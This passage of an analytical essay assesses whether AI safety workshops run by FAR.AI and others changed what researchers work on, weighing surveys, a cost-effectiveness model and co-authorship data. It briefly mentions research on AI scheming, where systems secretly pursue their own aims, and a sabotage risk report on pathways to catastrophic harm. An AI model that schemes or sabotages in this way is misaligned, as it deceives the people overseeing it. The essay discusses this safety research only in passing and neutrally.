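The series began as an introduction for outsiders, but its hosts soon described goals for people who already worked on AI risk. In New Orleans, Richard Ngo, who had introduced speakers in San Francisco, said the goals were to bridge different approaches to AI risk and to focus on concrete research. Tan wrote that the central focus was "uniting the global AI alignment community". By 2026, FAR.AI was describing the talks in Seoul as the efforts of "AI safety practitioners" to make their field more like engineering.

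The workshops continued to attract new speakers. Of the 35 people in the session list for *New Orleans Alignment Workshop*, only eight had given one of the published talks in San Francisco. The others included Sanjeev Arora and Elad Hazan of Princeton, who were known for their work in the theory of algorithms and in optimization. Hazan applied regret minimization, a way of making repeated decisions almost as well as the best fixed strategy, to safety methods in which AI systems debate each other. Arora spoke about how language models acquire complex skills, a topic researchers could study without any interest in safety.

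The San Diego workshop also had some speakers from outside the usual AI safety community. Santosh Vempala, a theorist at Georgia Tech, explained why language models make things up, and Kamalika Chaudhuri of Meta discussed the privacy problems of AI agents.

The workshops in Asia widened the series' geographic reach. Yinpeng Dong of Tsinghua University in Beijing spoke in both Singapore and Seoul. The Seoul programme also had speakers from Fudan University, the Chinese company Alibaba and South Korea's AI safety institute. FAR.AI named 26 speakers and panellists for Seoul, 14 of whom do not appear in its accounts of the earlier workshops.

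Many of those 14 were new to the series but had already worked on safety. Jesse Hoogland used the workshop to launch an alignment organization, and Iulian Serban works at LawZero, where the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio is developing AI that makes predictions without pursuing goals. Andreas Krause of ETH Zurich was closer to the audience Sutskever had wanted. He presented a method that lets a model learn from its users' corrections, a subject that would fit easily into ICML's main programme.

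The London workshop drew most heavily on people already in the field. *London Alignment Workshop 2026* lists 34 speakers, of whom eight worked at Google DeepMind, four at the UK's AI Security Institute, and many others at safety or governance organizations. But they did not all agree. Christopher Summerfield, who works at both Oxford and the institute, compared research on scheming, in which AI systems secretly pursue their own aims, with 1970s attempts to teach language to apes. He argued that circular methods may be misleading the researchers.

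Stephen Casper, who studies how well safeguards withstand tampering, has spoken at all seven workshops since San Francisco. All five organizers of the 2022 ML Safety Workshop have also appeared in the series: Hendrycks and Steinhardt in San Francisco, Song in New Orleans, and Nicholas Carlini and Victoria Krakovna in Vienna. Carlini told the Vienna audience that thousands of papers on adversarial attacks had achieved little and urged alignment researchers to choose their problems and tests more carefully.

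Speakers are not representative of all participants. About 40 of the more than 300 participants in San Diego gave talks or sat on panels, and organizers naturally choose speakers who already have something to say about safety. A curious professor who has not worked on safety would more likely be in the audience. Participants can look each other up in the event's app, but FAR.AI does not publish attendance lists, so outsiders cannot work out what share of participants are mainstream researchers.

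Lim describes attending as a newcomer. After research in physics and a job in industrial ML, Lim had joined the Cambridge fellowship to study whether "unlearning" methods remove dangerous knowledge from a model or only stop the model from revealing it. At the workshop, Lim had three or four scheduled meetings a day and asked many people why researchers mostly study a model's activations, which change with every input, instead of its fixed weights. Several responded by asking what exactly Lim wanted to find out, which proved more useful than a direct answer. Two people separately recommended the same expert, who then criticized the project as if reviewing a paper, and another researcher suggested working together after the fellowship.

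Lim had already decided to enter AI safety and valued these conversations more than the talks. They helped Lim do better research and meet colleagues. An established professor who had not decided to enter the field might have experienced the two days very differently.

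## Did the workshops change what researchers work on?

On its *Events* page, FAR.AI writes that its meetings shape the field by "informing policy and guiding research priorities". On the same page, Yoshua Bengio writes that FAR.AI's conferences support "coordinated global action on AI safety research", Anca Dragan says the Alignment Workshop is becoming her "go-to event in alignment", and Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin calls it the most productive academic event he has attended, relative to the time it took.

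This praise shows that busy people find the meetings worth their time. But the page does not name any projects that participants started or dropped because of a workshop, so it does not show that the workshops guided research priorities. It also does not support Bengio's claim with an example of joint action that would not have happened otherwise. Bengio and Dragan lead safety research, so their praise is not evidence that the workshops win over sceptics. FAR.AI's reports on single workshops have the same weakness. Tan wrote that the Vienna workshop had "advanced the dialogue on AI safety", but the supporting figures are counts of participants and talks.

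80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, argues more broadly in *AI safety fieldbuilding* that field-building works. Its evidence is that hardly anyone did safety research before 2017, while such research now appears regularly at conferences like NeurIPS. The organization attributes some of this growth to the rise of language models, but doubts that the field would have grown nearly as much without deliberate recruitment. Proving this would require an estimate of how much the field would have grown anyway. 80,000 Hours instead cites a survey in which over 60% of several hundred people in the field named a field-building project as a major influence on their careers.

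*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) describes a 2023 survey by Bergal's team at Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The team asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had most influenced their careers. University groups came up most often (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%) and effective altruism conferences (12%). No workshop at an ML conference appears in Bergal's table of common answers.

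That absence is weak evidence against the workshops, since the answers mainly reflect 2020 to 2022, before most of the workshops took place. But the survey cannot support the workshops either, because it left out people who encountered the same programmes and never entered the field, so it gives no success rate. Bergal also warns that some respondents came from field-building organizations, and that respondents may have thought of Coefficient's grantees because Coefficient was asking. Those grantees include both 80,000 Hours and FAR.AI's events, which Bergal lists among the team's largest, so the accounts of the funder, the host and the adviser are not independent.

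80,000 Hours makes a more careful claim about BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. BlueDot has taught more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in the field. 80,000 Hours assumes that the courses made each of these people about 10% more likely to join, and so credits BlueDot with nearly 100 careers. This is an estimate of the counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the courses. The 10% is a guess, but 80,000 Hours states it openly, so readers can dispute it.

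### The Center for AI Safety's estimate

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety made a similar estimate for the NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop, measuring the benefit in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of full-time research done now by a scientist of average ability for the ML community, working at peak productivity on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness.

The Center adjusted this value for other people and topics. A professor counted as 10 scientists, and an engineer or a PhD student as 0.1, although students could expect to count for more after graduating. Research on Trojans was 10 times as relevant as research on adversarial robustness, and research with little bearing on safety counted for nothing. Work done a year later was worth 20% less, because the Center thought that early work in a young field does more to shape it. For each participant, the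 calculation was:

QARYs = seniority × ability × the sum over 60 years of (research time × relevance × productivity × chance of still working in AI × time discount)

The benefit of the workshop is the total with it minus the total without it. The Center first supposed that every participant's research became more relevant by 0.01 for 60 years, or 0.6 QARYs each. This gave 340 QARYs, which implies about 570 participants, including authors who submitted papers and anyone who watched at least one full presentation. Weighting participants by seniority raised the total to 710. The Center then replaced the 0.01 with its own estimates of the shift, roughly 0.05 to 0.1, which raised the total to 5,200. Finally, it adjusted for changes in productivity, people leaving AI and the lower value of later work, which cut the total to 360. At a cost of $110,000, this comes to about 3,300 QARYs per $1 million.

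| Programme | Cost | Estimated QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS ML Safety social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Same workshop with $75,000 less prize money | $35,000 | 250 | 7,000 |
| NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Prize competition for detecting Trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Funding a talented scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Funding a talented PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

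The social looks best mainly because it cost about $15 per person. The Center counted everyone who stayed for more than five minutes, and its total comes to about half a QARY for each of them. A reader who checked the code found this surprisingly high for one evening. The Center cautioned that a social is hard to scale up, so a funder with more money would still need other programmes.

The Center did not publish a separate estimate for the prizes, but one can be calculated from the table. The extra $75,000 for prizes raises the benefit from 250 to 360 QARYs, a gain of 110, or about 1,500 per $1 million. That is less than half the average for the whole workshop. On these figures, organizers would do better to run two cheap workshops than one with large prizes, provided that a conference gave them a second slot.

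The other calculation tests the comparison with direct funding. The workshop's estimated benefit is proportional to the assumed shift in research, and its estimated cost-effectiveness is about 20 times that of paying a scientist. If the true shift was a twentieth of the assumed one, the workshop was no more cost-effective than paying a scientist.

An error that large is plausible because the assumed shift is so small. Leaving seniority aside, it is equivalent to three to six of the 570 participants permanently switching from irrelevant research to a topic like Trojan detection. If the true shift were a twentieth of that, it would take four to seven workshops to produce one such switch. A single lasting switch would therefore justify the workshop on the Center's terms, but the Center did not identify anyone who had made one.

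### The missing survey

The Center estimated the shift by asking people with experience of the programmes what participants worked on before and after. When it posted the results online, the alignment researcher Daniel Filan asked how it got the number of "conversions". Oliver Zhang of the Center explained the method and conceded that it was far from perfect. Zhang wrote that the Center would want to survey participants before and after future events, and that better methods might well contradict the current figures.

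Filan still had little sense of where the practitioners' numbers came from or why they believed them, so he thought the model could help the Center turn its own intuitions into decisions but was not useful for informing anyone else. Zhang had also argued that conversions did not affect the ranking of programmes much, since the assumed shifts differed only by a factor of about two. Filan pointed out that conversions would affect the ranking a great deal if workshops really converted 100 times as many people as socials, or the reverse.

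Filan is right about the evidence. The Center's own write-up called the method "not robust" and recommended comparing participants' research records before and after attending with those of a control group. No organizer of the conference workshops or the Alignment Workshops seems to have published such a comparison or the survey Zhang had in mind.

A before-and-after survey can be easy to run. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports anonymous phone polls of the audience at a Harvard talk by Soares, who co-wrote a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Of about 180 people in the audience, 89 completed both polls. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70%. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none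 lowered it. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimate and none raised it.

The result suggests that a single event can change what newcomers say, at least for an hour. But Kestin and Soares did not check whether the change lasted, and they acknowledge that people who have just heard a speaker may feel pressure to agree. Only eight of the 89 participants were faculty or academic researchers. The audience's initial risk estimates were also far higher than that of the typical AI researcher, who put the risk at 5% in 2023. To find out whether a workshop changed research, an organizer would have to repeat the poll a year later and look at what the participants had published.

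### Surveys, co-authorship and careers

A broad change in opinion might show up in surveys of the whole profession. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports two nearly identical surveys, one from the summer of 2022 with 738 respondents and one from October 2023 with 2,778. The ML Safety Workshop and the San Francisco workshop took place between them. In the first survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. In the second, that date moved up to 2047.

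Researchers' views of extreme risk changed much less. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by the survey's leader, respondents' median estimate of the probability of human extinction or a similar outcome has been at least 5% in every round since 2016. In 2023, respondents who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as everyone else. So this level of concern does not depend on an interest in AI safety, let alone on attending a workshop.

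The surveys could hardly have detected an effect of the workshops. The team wrote to about 20,000 researchers in 2023, and the two workshops had reached perhaps 650 people. Even if all of them had changed their minds, the median response would barely have moved.

A larger survey, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), gives a different picture of researchers' priorities. It covered more than 4,000 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. Karanam, a member of the team, summed up their answer on extinction in the title *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. AI Impacts criticizes the survey for its 4% response rate, compared with 15% for its own, and for being less transparent about how it chose whom to invite. The two findings are compatible, since someone can put the chance of extinction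 at 5% and still worry more about other things. A single round of either survey cannot show a trend. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) still used the 2023 answers as its human benchmark.

There is more direct evidence that the workshops had no effect on many researchers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. This was two years after Sutskever set out to expose mainstream researchers to those ideas.

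Co-authorship studies don't rely on researchers' stated opinions. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) identified 6,442 papers on safety or ethics among 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords to classify researchers as safety, ethics or mixed, and found that 83.1% of co-authorship links joined people in the same category. Within five co-authorship links, 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels were assigned at random.

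The divide is real, but the headline figure may overstate it. About half of the authors with two or more papers were in the mixed category. Roytburg and Miller stress that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the two groups. With random group labels the figure was still 53%, so most of this concentration comes from a few prolific co-authors who connect authors regardless of group.

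These numbers can't show whether SoLaR brought the two groups together, because Roytburg and Miller pooled years from before and after the first SoLaR workshop and left out most workshop papers. Roytburg and Miller recommend joint workshops in which mixed panels review the papers, whereas SoLaR gave its sociotechnical track separate reviewers from 2024.

The later careers of workshop speakers are more vivid evidence but just as hard to interpret. Sam Bowman gave a lightning talk in San Francisco in 2023. In December 2025 he presented Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4. The report took six months and described nine pathways to catastrophic harm, according to *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*. But his 2023 talk was already about scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that may know more than their supervisors, so he had taken up safety research before the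 workshop. The AI company staff who helped organize that workshop would naturally have invited academics whose work interested them. If a speaker later joined one of these companies, the workshop might have persuaded them, introduced them to a future colleague or made no difference.

Comparing research before and after the workshops would not isolate their effect, because other events in the same period could also have led researchers to work on safety. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, nine days before the ML Safety Workshop. Grace and colleagues list two widely signed open letters on AI risk and the first moves toward regulation among the events of the following year. Bergal's team alone gave away more than $150 million in 2025, and AI companies were hiring, sometimes for millions of dollars a year.

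Comparing participants with other researchers would remove the influences that everyone shared, but people who apply to a safety workshop are already more interested in safety than those who don't. Because FAR.AI turns applicants away, it could instead compare the later publications of people who narrowly got in and people who narrowly missed out, or choose among borderline applicants by lottery and compare those groups. The groups from one workshop would be small, so only a large effect would be visible, but FAR.AI has run seven workshops and could combine results from several.

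### Sympathizers, relabelling and dilution

Critics have also given reasons to expect little effect, or a bad one. One is that workshops gather people who already agree. In a comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, a reader complained about an "echo chambre" at a different event in 2026. The reader wrote that its organizers had invited people partly because they shared certain ideas, told them to read memos promoting those ideas, and then presented a poll of them as the view of the field's leaders. The Alignment Workshops also select their participants. Lim thought this helped conversation, because "everyone had already passed a certain bar".

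Bergal has a good reply to this objection. In Bergal's experience, events often affect people who have followed a subject abstractly online and who start to consider changing careers once they meet others in a similar position. If so, sympathetic participants are the most promising, since the workshop has to turn their interest into work rather than convince them. This supports the workshops as a way to recruit people, but gives up part of the original aim of reaching outsiders.

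The second worry is that researchers relabel what they were already doing, which both the ML Safety Workshop and SoLaR left room for. In a discussion under Bergal's post, one commenter wrote that people have a "surprising skill" for taking promising approaches and redefining them to attract talent or investment. A related doubt came up in an older debate about *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, where a commenter had the impression that most academics who supervise safety research lack good ideas about long-term alignment.

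The Center for AI Safety largely accepted this. It assumed in its model that authors did not do significantly more relevant research while preparing their workshop papers. All of the expected benefit came from a slight shift in what they studied afterward, which the Center thought the written analysis of existential risk might have encouraged. If academics already produce work that matters for safety, as the older post argued, relabelling it can still help safety researchers find it. But relabelling adds no research, so it cannot support an estimate in research years. Defending the 360 QARYs requires evidence that authors' later papers changed.

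The third objection is that AI safety may become respectable by losing its concern with existential risk. The commenter under Bergal's post thought that people in AI safety do the most good by helping others understand the stakes, and very little through their research. On that view, even many new robustness papers would not make up for a vaguer message. Bergal admits that field-building can do harm "by misrepresenting key ideas to broad audiences", and 80,000 Hours warns that it can steer people toward less useful work. Both believe the benefits have outweighed such harms, but neither offers a measurement.

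There are some signs that the workshops' focus on AI safety is being diluted. FAR.AI now describes its aim as building a field of "trustworthy & secure AI", a phrase that could also describe work on ordinary commercial software. Yet it still mentioned the risks of artificial general intelligence in its invitation to the Seoul workshop, and Bowman's talk in San Diego covered catastrophic harm in more detail than most of the speculative talks of 2023. Official workshops are more vulnerable to dilution because their organizers have less control over the programme.

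Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* say that a preoccupation with speculative futures distracts from discrimination, privacy and labor rights. They would see less time spent on extinction at safety workshops as an improvement. Whether this shift is a loss therefore depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is.
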